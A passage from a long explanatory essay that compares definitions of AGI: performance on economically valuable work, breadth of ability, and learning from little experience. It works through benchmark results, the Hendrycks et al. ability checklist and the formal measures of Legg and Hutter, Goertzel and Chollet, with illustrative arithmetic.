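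*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The agents got the same brief and files as the freelancer who had done each project, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That figure dates from October 2025, before the release of any of the models discussed next, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

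More recent figures come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model. It gives no GDPval score, but it reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it classes as professional work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 53.6% and 18.1%. Because the AutomationBench score more than doubled from one model to the next, it is weak evidence of where the limit is. Astra's results are also very uneven. It scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, another of the professional tests, but only 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data-science tasks. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model and reported the best score at any level of effort.

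None of these tests samples "most economically valuable work". GDPval concentrates on occupations whose work is largely digital, and the Remote Labor Index covers only jobs that a freelancer can do from home. Good results on both would be little evidence that a system could do the work on a hospital ward or a building site.

### Why whole projects are harder

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out in the same month with very different results, about 50% and 2.5%. Part of the difference comes from scoring. A model that loses a GDPval comparison may still have produced usable work, while a Remote Labor Index project counts as a failure if a client would reject it. The kinds of work also differ, since the index's freelance projects include a lot of video, audio and 3D design. The two percentages therefore exaggerate the gap between tasks and projects, but there are good reasons to expect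 a real gap.

Somebody has already done part of the work before a well-specified task reaches the model. They have decided what product is needed and picked out the relevant files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context about a task. In an actual job, employees often have to find that context themselves. For example, an accountant has to notice that an invoice is missing and work out whom to ask for it.

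Partial credit can also overstate how often a system completes a whole project. Suppose a project has ten parts and a system gets each one right 90% of the time. With partial credit, it scores 90% on average. If the client needs all ten parts to be right, and the errors are independent, it succeeds only 35% of the time. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks.

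Tests designed for people can also leave out whatever every human candidate can do. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that their designers meant them to distinguish between people or to judge whether a person is fit for something. An accountancy exam, for example, doesn't test whether a candidate will remember on Thursday what a client said on Monday. A good sample of work is strong evidence that a human applicant can do the rest of the job, but weaker evidence for a machine, which may lack an ability that nobody thought to test.

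### The case for judging by work

*Beyond the Turing Test*, a blog essay from the GPT-4 period, proposes asking whether AI can "hold down a job" instead of whether it can think. This has a practical advantage over any published benchmark because a job keeps producing new tasks. Test questions leak into training data, and developers can train systems on similar ones, but a system that keeps satisfying an employer is unlikely to be doing so by remembering the answers.

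The definition also focuses on what most people want to know about AGI. If machines took over most paid work, governments would have to replace the lost income tax, and millions of people would need another way to earn a living. This would happen whether the machines had learned their jobs from ten examples or ten million, so an economist or a finance minister has good reason to use a definition that ignores the difference.

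Ignoring the method also avoids a kind of prejudice, since a definition that required human-like reasoning could exclude a machine that did everything better than people in some unfamiliar way. Pennachin and Goertzel held in 2007 that intelligence is about "what, not how". A client who receives accurate accounts, for example, has no practical reason to ask how the system produced them.

The definition is only partly observable. An employer can see whether a particular job gets done, but "most economically valuable work" has to be added up from millions of jobs, and the Charter gives no rule for doing so. If people use actual employment as the measure, the result depends on prices, licensing laws and customers' habits as well as ability. A machine might be able to do a surgeon's job years before any hospital could legally use it.

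### The case against

The main objection is that much paid work is repetitive. A payroll clerk runs much the same process every month, and a solicitor who handles house sales takes each one through the same steps. A rich enough developer could list the kinds of task that make up most of the economy, collect thousands of examples of each and train a system on them all. That would be a larger version of the invented system Drill, and its makers would do the adapting by deciding what data to collect.

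Suppose driverless farm machines had appeared in 1800, in a country where most people worked on the land, and could plough, sow, weed and harvest better than any labourer. They would have been highly autonomous and would have outperformed people at most of the economically valuable work of the time. But nobody would call a combine harvester generally intelligent just because most work was farm work when it appeared.

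The history of real farms suggests a defence. As machines took over farm work, people moved to other work, and the list of valuable jobs changed. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher also writing for the OECD, expects the same with AI, with people moving to tasks such as setting goals for AI systems, monitoring them and preparing their training material. The Charter doesn't specify whether "most economically valuable work" means a fixed list, such as the jobs of 2018, or whatever people are doing for pay at the time. Drill would need to master a fixed list only once, but keeping up with changing work would be much harder without learning.

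Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the economic standard itself. Responding to a claim by OpenAI's president that an AGI era had begun, she argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Information Age, 2026). A parent who looks after a toddler at home earns nothing, while a nanny earns a wage for the same work. If more parents hired nannies, the list of economically valuable work would change, and a machine might be judged differently even though its abilities were the same. This is a strong objection to economic value as a measure of intelligence, but a weak one for anybody who only wants to know what will happen to the labour market.

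### The unfamiliar 5%

Defenders of the economic definition can reply that jobs are less repetitive than they look. A payroll clerk occasionally has to handle an employee who moved abroad mid-month, or a new tax rule that the software doesn't support yet. If real jobs contain enough of these cases, a system that can't deal with anything new will fail at the jobs, and the definition will exclude it without a separate requirement for learning.

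Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose 95% of the cases in a job are familiar to a system, and it handles 98% of those correctly. The other 5% are unfamiliar, and it handles only 30% of those. Its average success rate is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.946, or 94.6%.

A system that handles 94.6% of cases correctly looks like a competent worker. But if a job has 20 independent steps, each with the same mixture of cases, and one mistake ruins the job, the system completes it with probability 0.946<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. Unfamiliar cases make up only 5% of the total but cause nearly two thirds of the mistakes.

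| Worker | Average per step | Completes a 20-step job |
|---|---|---|
| The system as described | 94.6% | 33% |
| The same system, made perfect on familiar cases | 96.5% | 49% |
| An employee: 98% on familiar cases, 80% on unfamiliar ones | 97.1% | 56% |
| A system as good on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones | 98.0% | 67% |

The system would gain less from more practice on familiar work than from an ordinary ability to cope with surprises. Even if it never made another mistake on a familiar case, it would do worse than the employee. A short test could easily miss this gap, because the system and the employee are only 2.5 percentage points apart on the average step, and chance can move a score on a 220-case test by about 3 points in either direction. A test built from representative work, as GDPval is, may also contain few very unusual cases.

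The 33% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the unfamiliar cases all fall in the same 5% of jobs, and the rest are entirely routine, the system completes about 63% of jobs with the same average success rate per step. It would also do better if it could notice and correct its mistakes, as people do. An employer might accept a 33% success rate if the system is very cheap and a person can check the results quickly, but a system that needs this much checking is hardly "highly autonomous".

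A critic has a better reply than any of these: the developer can retrain the system. Many cases that are rare at one firm are common across the whole economy, so a developer can collect them from thousands of customers and add them to the next round of training. If this reduces the unfamiliar share from 5% to 1%, the system completes 58% of its 20-step jobs, slightly more than the employee, without getting any better at handling new cases. Unfamiliar cases therefore limit Drill only to the extent that they do not recur, or that they change faster than the developer can collect them. How much real work involves such cases is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a lot between, say, payroll and running a small business.

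Doing most economically valuable work is enough for someone who wants to know what AI will do to jobs, but it does not establish that a machine can learn. A stricter employment test would come much closer. An employer could give a system a job, forbid its makers to retrain it, and check whether it still did the job well after a year in which the products, rules and colleagues had changed. A system that had only been drilled on the original tasks would fail. One that passed would have shown some continual learning, the ability to keep and build on what it learns in use. If it worked as a single copy, with no data from other customers, it would also have had to learn from roughly as much experience as an employee gets.

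## Is human-level breadth of knowledge and ability enough?

Under the breadth definition, a system is human-level AGI if its knowledge and abilities are as broad as a person's, whatever jobs it can or can't do. Some well-qualified researchers think LLMs already meet this standard, and two of them said so as early as 2023.

### The argument from language

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in Noema that people would one day recognise the LLMs of 2023 as the first true examples of AGI. They contrasted these models with programs like MYCIN, which only diagnosed bacterial infections in the 1970s. In their view, training one system on several such tasks would not have made it general, because it would still do only what its engineers had planned. They considered LLMs different because they performed competently on tasks that nobody had trained them for.

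The two authors listed five ways in which these models were general: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input they accept (such as text and images), the languages they use, and their ability to take instructions. The last matters most to the argument. One of their examples is the made-up word "equiantonyms", meaning opposites with the same number of letters, such as "more" and "less". A user can explain the word in a sentence and ask for other pairs. The task is new, although it combines two very familiar things, opposites and letter counts.

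In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here," Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig admitted that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. But they compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was general-purpose despite being far slower and less reliable than today's machines. They wrote that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence. That seems too generous to the models, because an assistant that never invented a court case would only be as good as a careful paralegal.

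Marcus (2023) replied about a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He compared the claim to a belief he attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Past overconfidence is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show what the 2023 models could or couldn't do.

When Agüera y Arcas restated his case to Musser in September 2026, he suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes all other tasks possible for a system. To predict the next word well in both chemistry textbooks and family quarrels, a model has to learn a lot about chemistry and families. Users can then describe any task to the model in words, and the model can use other programs for what it does poorly. He accepts that language and reasoning can be separate in people, since some patients with brain damage lose language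 but can still do mathematics or play chess, but he says there is no clean separation between the two in LLMs.

This explains why people can ask an LLM to do anything, but not why it would do everything well. For example, a system can understand the request "Remember this conversation next month" without having the lasting memory needed to fulfill it.

Two AGI pioneers gave Musser other objections. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, which is an objection about learning, not breadth. Goertzel, who had been using GPT-6 Astra, said that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first point is an odd objection to a claim of human-level ability, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do, and nothing more, would easily meet the breadth definition.

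### The 2026 comment in Nature

In their Nature comment piece *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. All four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields including philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth (abilities across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each domain).

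They spend much of their argument rejecting requirements that no person meets. Nobody is perfect or has mastered every subject, so AGI doesn't have to be perfect or universal either. It doesn't have to exceed human ability or work like a human brain. It doesn't need a body that moves, since Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on being able to move. LLMs invent facts, but people have false memories and biases, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

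Chen and colleagues then set out three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university had found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the best LLMs had reached the lower two tiers, and concluded that if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

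The argument is strongest as a case for judging machines and people by the same standard, because people credit strangers with general intelligence on much less evidence than this. It is weaker on learning. Johnson reports that its proponents reject "instant learning" as a requirement because it would hold machines to a higher standard than individual people. That is fair, but the learning definition requires only learning at about a human pace.

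In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that Chen and colleagues had confused success on benchmarks with general intelligence. They cited a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons were also right about pictures they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. Similarly, they argued, an LLM's correct answers don't show that it reached them intelligently.

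The pigeons are a good argument against relying on one kind of test. But an experimenter could expose their limits by changing the task, without examining their brains, so the example supports making behavioural tests more varied rather than abandoning them. The same reply describes a study in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. This is also a difference in behaviour, and it is important for anyone who relies on the answers.

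*AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature by Vannacci (2026), objected to comparing LLMs with people. He wrote that we infer intelligence in people because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas statistical text prediction explains what LLMs do. To establish AGI, researchers would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. This standard looks impossible to meet, because any machine's behaviour has some mechanism behind it, and the machine would stop qualifying once its engineers fully understood it. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Knowing that LLMs predict text also explains less than Vannacci suggests. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful".

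### Separating performance from generality

Google DeepMind researchers had already proposed a way to make such disputes more precise in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023). The paper describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It rates performance (how well a system does something) separately from generality (how wide a range of things it does). Agüera y Arcas draws the same distinction when he contrasts pocket calculators with the first LLMs.

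Much of the 2023 argument looks less contradictory on these two scales. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a claim about generality, while most of the faults critics found were in performance, so both sides could be right.

However, a system can pass a "most tasks" standard and still have a serious gap, because counting tasks does not show whether the failures have a common cause. Suppose a system beats the typical adult on 90 tasks out of 100, and the ten it fails all involve remembering what happened last week. It passes easily, but it would struggle with any project longer than a few days.

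### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, tries to avoid this by testing the abilities that tasks depend on. It takes these abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on which test scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow or resemble that theory. The definition gives ten broad abilities 10 points each and counts a system that scores all 100 as AGI.

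| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
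| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

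GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 out of 70 on everything else. The scores are human graders' judgements, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect others to make their own estimates.

The models score zero for long-term memory storage because in-context learning leaves no lasting change in them. Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs or letting them search a database of notes. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. It would accept an added module that kept adjusting the model itself in response to experience.

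This is partly a dispute about what counts as part of the system. An assistant with no memory but thorough notes can still tell a client what they agreed last month. Whether the assistant also gets better at the job depends on how much of a skill can be written down.

The scores are now well out of date. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score does not describe Astra. *MemGround* (2026) tests the memory of newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with text games in which they unlock files and put fragments of memory in the right order. The models first play with only their input and what they learned in training. GPT-5.2 also plays with two add-on memory systems, which shows how much an add-on helps. But the test doesn't give a score that could replace the zero in the table.

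### How much one missing ability should cost

Imagine a system that matches a well-educated adult on nine of the ten abilities and cannot store new memories at all. Its ordinary average is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%.

*A Definition of AGI* warns that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that its total score hides, and recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

A geometric mean penalizes the gap much more than an arithmetic mean does. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and because one of them is zero, the result is zero.

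Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed using stricter averages like this one. He argued that an ordinary average lets a strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another, whereas abilities in a working mind depend on one another. His formula covers a whole family of averages:

AGI<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

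Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores, and p determines how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati didn't want to choose one value, so his combined measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

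| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because its memory score is zero, but Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula usable. The result depends heavily on that number. If it is one millionth of the human level, which reproduces his figure for GPT-5, the imagined system with nine perfect abilities and a zero in the tenth gets 25% instead of 0. With one thousandth it gets 50%, and with one billionth about 13%. No test of memory could tell these three substitutes apart, so the exact percentages mean very little whenever a score is zero.

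The stricter averages better show where an improvement would matter. Fourati considers a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in its memory score, which rises from 0 to 30%. The ordinary average goes up by only 3 points, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%.

A geometric mean would also put the general intelligence of somebody blind from birth close to zero, because they would score close to zero on visual processing. An ordinary average would give them a higher score, but still less than 100%. Chen and colleagues' point about Hawking applies here, because a person can lack an entire sense and still be able to think about anything. Lacking memory does seem worse than lacking sight for a system that has to learn, but that is a judgement about which abilities are essential, and it can't be derived from a formula for averaging them.

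### Why a person's test scores say more than a machine's

Psychologists consistently find that people who do well on one of the ten broad abilities are likely to do well on the others. Fourati cites this as evidence that the abilities support one another. Because of this pattern, an employer can infer the rest of an applicant's abilities from a few good results.

The pattern need not hold in machines. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities are highly correlated with the amount of computing power used in training. A correlation across models shows that models that are better at one thing are usually better at others, but not that any single model is equally good at everything, so it is weaker evidence of general intelligence in machines than it first appears. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores improved on seven of the ten abilities and did not change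 on the other three, including memory storage, which stayed at zero. If every model scores zero on an ability, that ability cannot correlate with anything and may not show up in such a study.

The same difficulty affects Chen and colleagues' demand for consistency. When a stranger solves a hard physics problem, we assume she will also remember solving it, because almost everyone who can do physics can also remember yesterday. An LLM's solution doesn't support that assumption, so we have a reason beyond prejudice in favour of people to credit the stranger on less evidence.

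### Broad, shallow intelligence

Marcus agrees that LLMs are broad. In early 2025 he called them "broad, shallow intelligence", meaning that they can attempt many kinds of problem and their answers nearly always sound right, but nobody can be sure which ones are right. He was applying a definition of AGI he had proposed in 2022, after consulting Goertzel and Legg. It requires an AGI to be flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person. He also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so he accepts a checklist of abilities as long as it is demanding enough.

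"Shallow" can mean several things, though. Chen and colleagues use depth to mean strong performance within a domain, and a gold medal is good evidence of that. Marcus uses it to mean solving a problem about a river by reasoning about boats and rivers, not by imitating similar-looking problems. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, go further, requiring a system to create new concepts, reconcile them by giving reasons, and keep a consistent identity over time. A model could be deep in the first sense and shallow in the other two.

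Some of the examples Marcus gave in 2025 have held up better than others. One kind was the altered puzzle, such as a river-crossing problem that resembles the one about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage but has a different solution, or chess with unusual rules. LLMs often gave the answer to the familiar version. Rerunning those exact puzzles on a 2026 model would prove little, because they have been public for well over a year and Marcus suspected that particular failures disappeared after people shared them. A fair retest would need many new variations, given to people as well as models.

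Marcus wrote in early 2025 that LLMs regularly made foolish mathematical errors. That complaint is weaker now, because *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics later the same year. But some of the paper's sample questions are easy, such as one about counting coloured pens, so the score doesn't prove that the errors have gone.

His complaint about invented facts has held up better. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks questions in a wide range of technical fields. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a correct answer earns points, a false one loses points, and declining to answer scores zero. A model that gets 60% right and 35% wrong would score 25, while one that gets 45% right and 10% wrong, because it declines whenever it is unsure, would score 35.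 In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy it had recorded on this test but still did worse than the leading models on hallucination. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the result shows that a model can set a record for knowledge without being the best at recognising what it doesn't know.

Unreliability is a much better objection to the 2023 claim than the models' lack of any particular skill. Chen and colleagues are right that people make mistakes too, but a competent accountant makes most of her mistakes in difficult cases, and she often knows which cases those are. If an LLM's mistakes are scattered among easy questions and come with the same confidence as its correct answers, someone has to check every answer, even if the LLM makes no more mistakes than the accountant.

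### How far stored knowledge can go

A system's score on a broad test can also come largely from what it already knows. *A Definition of AGI* gives 15 of its 100 points to the items that most directly test learning: 10 for long-term memory storage, 4 for finding the rule behind some examples, and 1 for working out an unstated rule from feedback. A system that failed all of them could still score 85%. GPT-5 got 2 of these 15 points and 55 of the other 85.

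The invented system Drill, with its 1,000 trained skills, could therefore get most of the way to AGI on this scale if its makers chose the tasks well. *A Definition of AGI* notes a version of this problem, that companies sometimes train models on questions very similar to the tests, and advises evaluators to rephrase the questions or use different ones. This would catch a model that had memorised particular answers, but not Drill, which can actually do the tasks it trained on, however they are worded.

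A system could not score 100% through drill alone, because it would have to store new memories and find new rules. But even a perfect score would not show how quickly the system learns. The memory tests check whether it can remember a story, a procedure or a shopping list, and the reasoning tests use short puzzles. None of them measures how many examples a system needs to learn a skill as large as bookkeeping or a foreign language, so a system could pass them all and still need a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn a new trade.

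## How can learning from little experience be defined precisely?

To compare how much experience two systems need, a researcher has to decide what counts as experience, how to account for what each system already knew, and which tasks to use. The best-known formulas for general intelligence, by Legg and Marcus Hutter, by Goertzel, and by Chollet, handle these points differently, and only Chollet's has a separate term for experience.

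### Reward in every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses expert definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds with observations and a numerical reward from 0 to 1.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The game is the environment, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

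Their formula adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- Υ(π) (upsilon of pi) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ over its whole lifetime.
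- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. Most long irregular strings have high complexity, because no short program produces them.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that the weighted results are added together.

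There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58, which hardly anyone would call the intelligent answer. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that expect simple patterns.

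Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. One agent is perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the others. A second agent is mediocre in the simplest and perfect in the other two.

| Environment | Weight | Narrow agent's reward | Broad agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
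| **Weighted total** | | **0.25** | **about 0.157** |

The narrow agent scores higher, although most people would call the other one more general. In most of Legg and Hutter's own examples, the more general agent scores higher. They argue that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low, because chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher. So the measure favours breadth among simple environments, but breadth among complex ones adds little to the score.

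*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes this objection more generally. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the paper argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. The exact cut-off is debatable, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight but also allows up to twice as many programs. Some finite cut-off must exist, though, because the weights add up to a finite total.

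### What slow learning costs

Legg and Hutter's formula does not penalize an agent for the experience it uses, but the agent can lose reward while it is learning. In one of their example environments, the agent receives a reward of 2<sup>−k</sup> in round k (1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8) if its action differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates from the start receives 1 in total, while one that starts alternating only in the fourth round receives 1/8. How much an agent loses depends on when the environment gives reward. If all the reward came after a million rounds, an agent could take most of that time to learn and lose nothing.

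The formula deducts nothing for knowledge the agent started with. If a programmer had built in the rule "always alternate", the agent would collect the same reward as one that discovered the rule immediately. Nobody could build in the right behaviour for every computable environment, so an agent with a very high total would almost certainly have to learn. But the formula would still score a well-informed agent and a fast learner equally in any environment where they earned the same reward.

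This fits awkwardly with Legg and Hutter's discussion, in the same paper, of whether a child is as intelligent as an adult. They call the ability to solve a hard problem immediately "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence", and conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. That is close to the learning definition, but their formula measures that ability only through lost reward.

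They deliberately left out computing power, and rejected definitions like Wang's that make limited resources part of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting brain size, but a weaker one against counting experience, because people do call a pupil who understands after one example quicker than a pupil who needs fifty.

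### Choosing the environments that matter

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) proposes a measure intended to better fit people and practical AI systems, which have some general ability but are also specialised. This measure, "pragmatic general intelligence", scores how well an agent achieves goals in environments, with weights on both. The weights can reflect how likely or relevant each goal or environment is for the systems under study, instead of the length of the shortest program that describes it.

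In a simplified version, suppose the same three environments make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the situations the agents will face, from simplest to most complex. The narrow agent now scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while the broad agent scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.95.

Goertzel's second measure, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", adjusts for the computational resources the agent used. If the broad agent needed 20 times as much computing as the narrow one, dividing by resources would reduce its score to 0.0475, and the narrow agent would again score higher. Goertzel also proposed a separate measure of how general a system is, so that efficiency alone wouldn't qualify a narrow system as a general intelligence.

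Goertzel's efficient measure, though, penalises systems for the computing they use, not the amount of experience they need. If two systems did equally well, one that processed a million examples with little computing would score higher than one that studied a single example for a week on a supercomputer.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts from the difference between having a skill and being able to acquire one. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, but a chess program may play well only because its engineers worked out how and wrote that into the code. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

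He argued that developers can "buy" skill either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. His example of the second is a lookup table that stores situations with a good action for each, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data, such a table could play any video game well, but it would still have almost no ability to deal with a situation unlike the stored ones.

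OpenAI Five, a more sophisticated example, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It also played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters. A person with 45,000 years of practice would presumably have coped with an unfamiliar character.

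Chollet distinguished systems by how far they can go beyond what they have already met:

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A program that works through every possible game of noughts and crosses |
| Local | New cases from a familiar distribution | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs of the usual kind |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
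| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A person learning a subject that did not exist when they were born |

The last example illustrates Chollet's claim that people today can handle situations no earlier human experienced. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks in human life.

A task may be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who can then prepare the system for it. Chollet therefore wanted to measure *developer-aware generalisation*, which counts a situation as new only if neither the system nor its developers have met it before. Otherwise a team could write a special solution for each type of question in an intelligence test and present the collection as a general problem-solver.

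### Difficulty divided by priors and experience

Chollet's formula compares how far a system had to generalise with how much information it had. He defines both using the shortest program that would do the task well enough, which he calls the solution.

**Priors (P)** are the fraction of the information in the solution that the system contains before training. P ranges from 0, when the system contains nothing relevant, to 1, when it contains the whole solution. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a system that knows all about whales has almost no prior for playing chess.

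**Experience (E)** is the relevant new information the system receives during training, added up step by step and measured on the same scale. If a fast learner understands something after ten steps, the next 90 repetitions add nothing to its experience, while all 100 steps count for a slow learner that needs them.

**Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the fraction of the solution not explained by the system's initial state together with the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that these two explain the whole solution.

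Chollet illustrates the difficulty with points on a line. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 false and 0.15 true. The simple rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is true. A longer program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can require keeping more information than the simplest explanation of past data contains. This differs from Legg and Hutter's emphasis on simplicity, although one example doesn't show that longer rules are usually better.

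The complete formula is:

I = Avg<sub>T∈scope</sub> [ω<sub>T</sub> × θ<sub>T</sub> × Σ<sub>C</sub> p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

I is the system's intelligence over a chosen scope, or set of tasks, and T is one task in it. θ<sub>T</sub> (theta) is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω<sub>T</sub> (omega) is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. GD and E can differ between courses. Avg is the average over all tasks. Courses that end in failure add nothing, so a system that succeeds only half the time gets less credit than one that always does.

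Now suppose two systems face the same task, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.2. They study the same lessons and reach the same skill. The first understands at once, with experience of 0.1. The second learns nothing until its eighth time through, so its experience is 0.8. Leaving aside the value, skill and probability terms, which are the same for both, their scores are:

- fast learner: 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2.0
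- slow learner: 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6

A test of final skill would show no difference between them. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, because in Chollet's full theory the quantities limit one another and can't be chosen freely.

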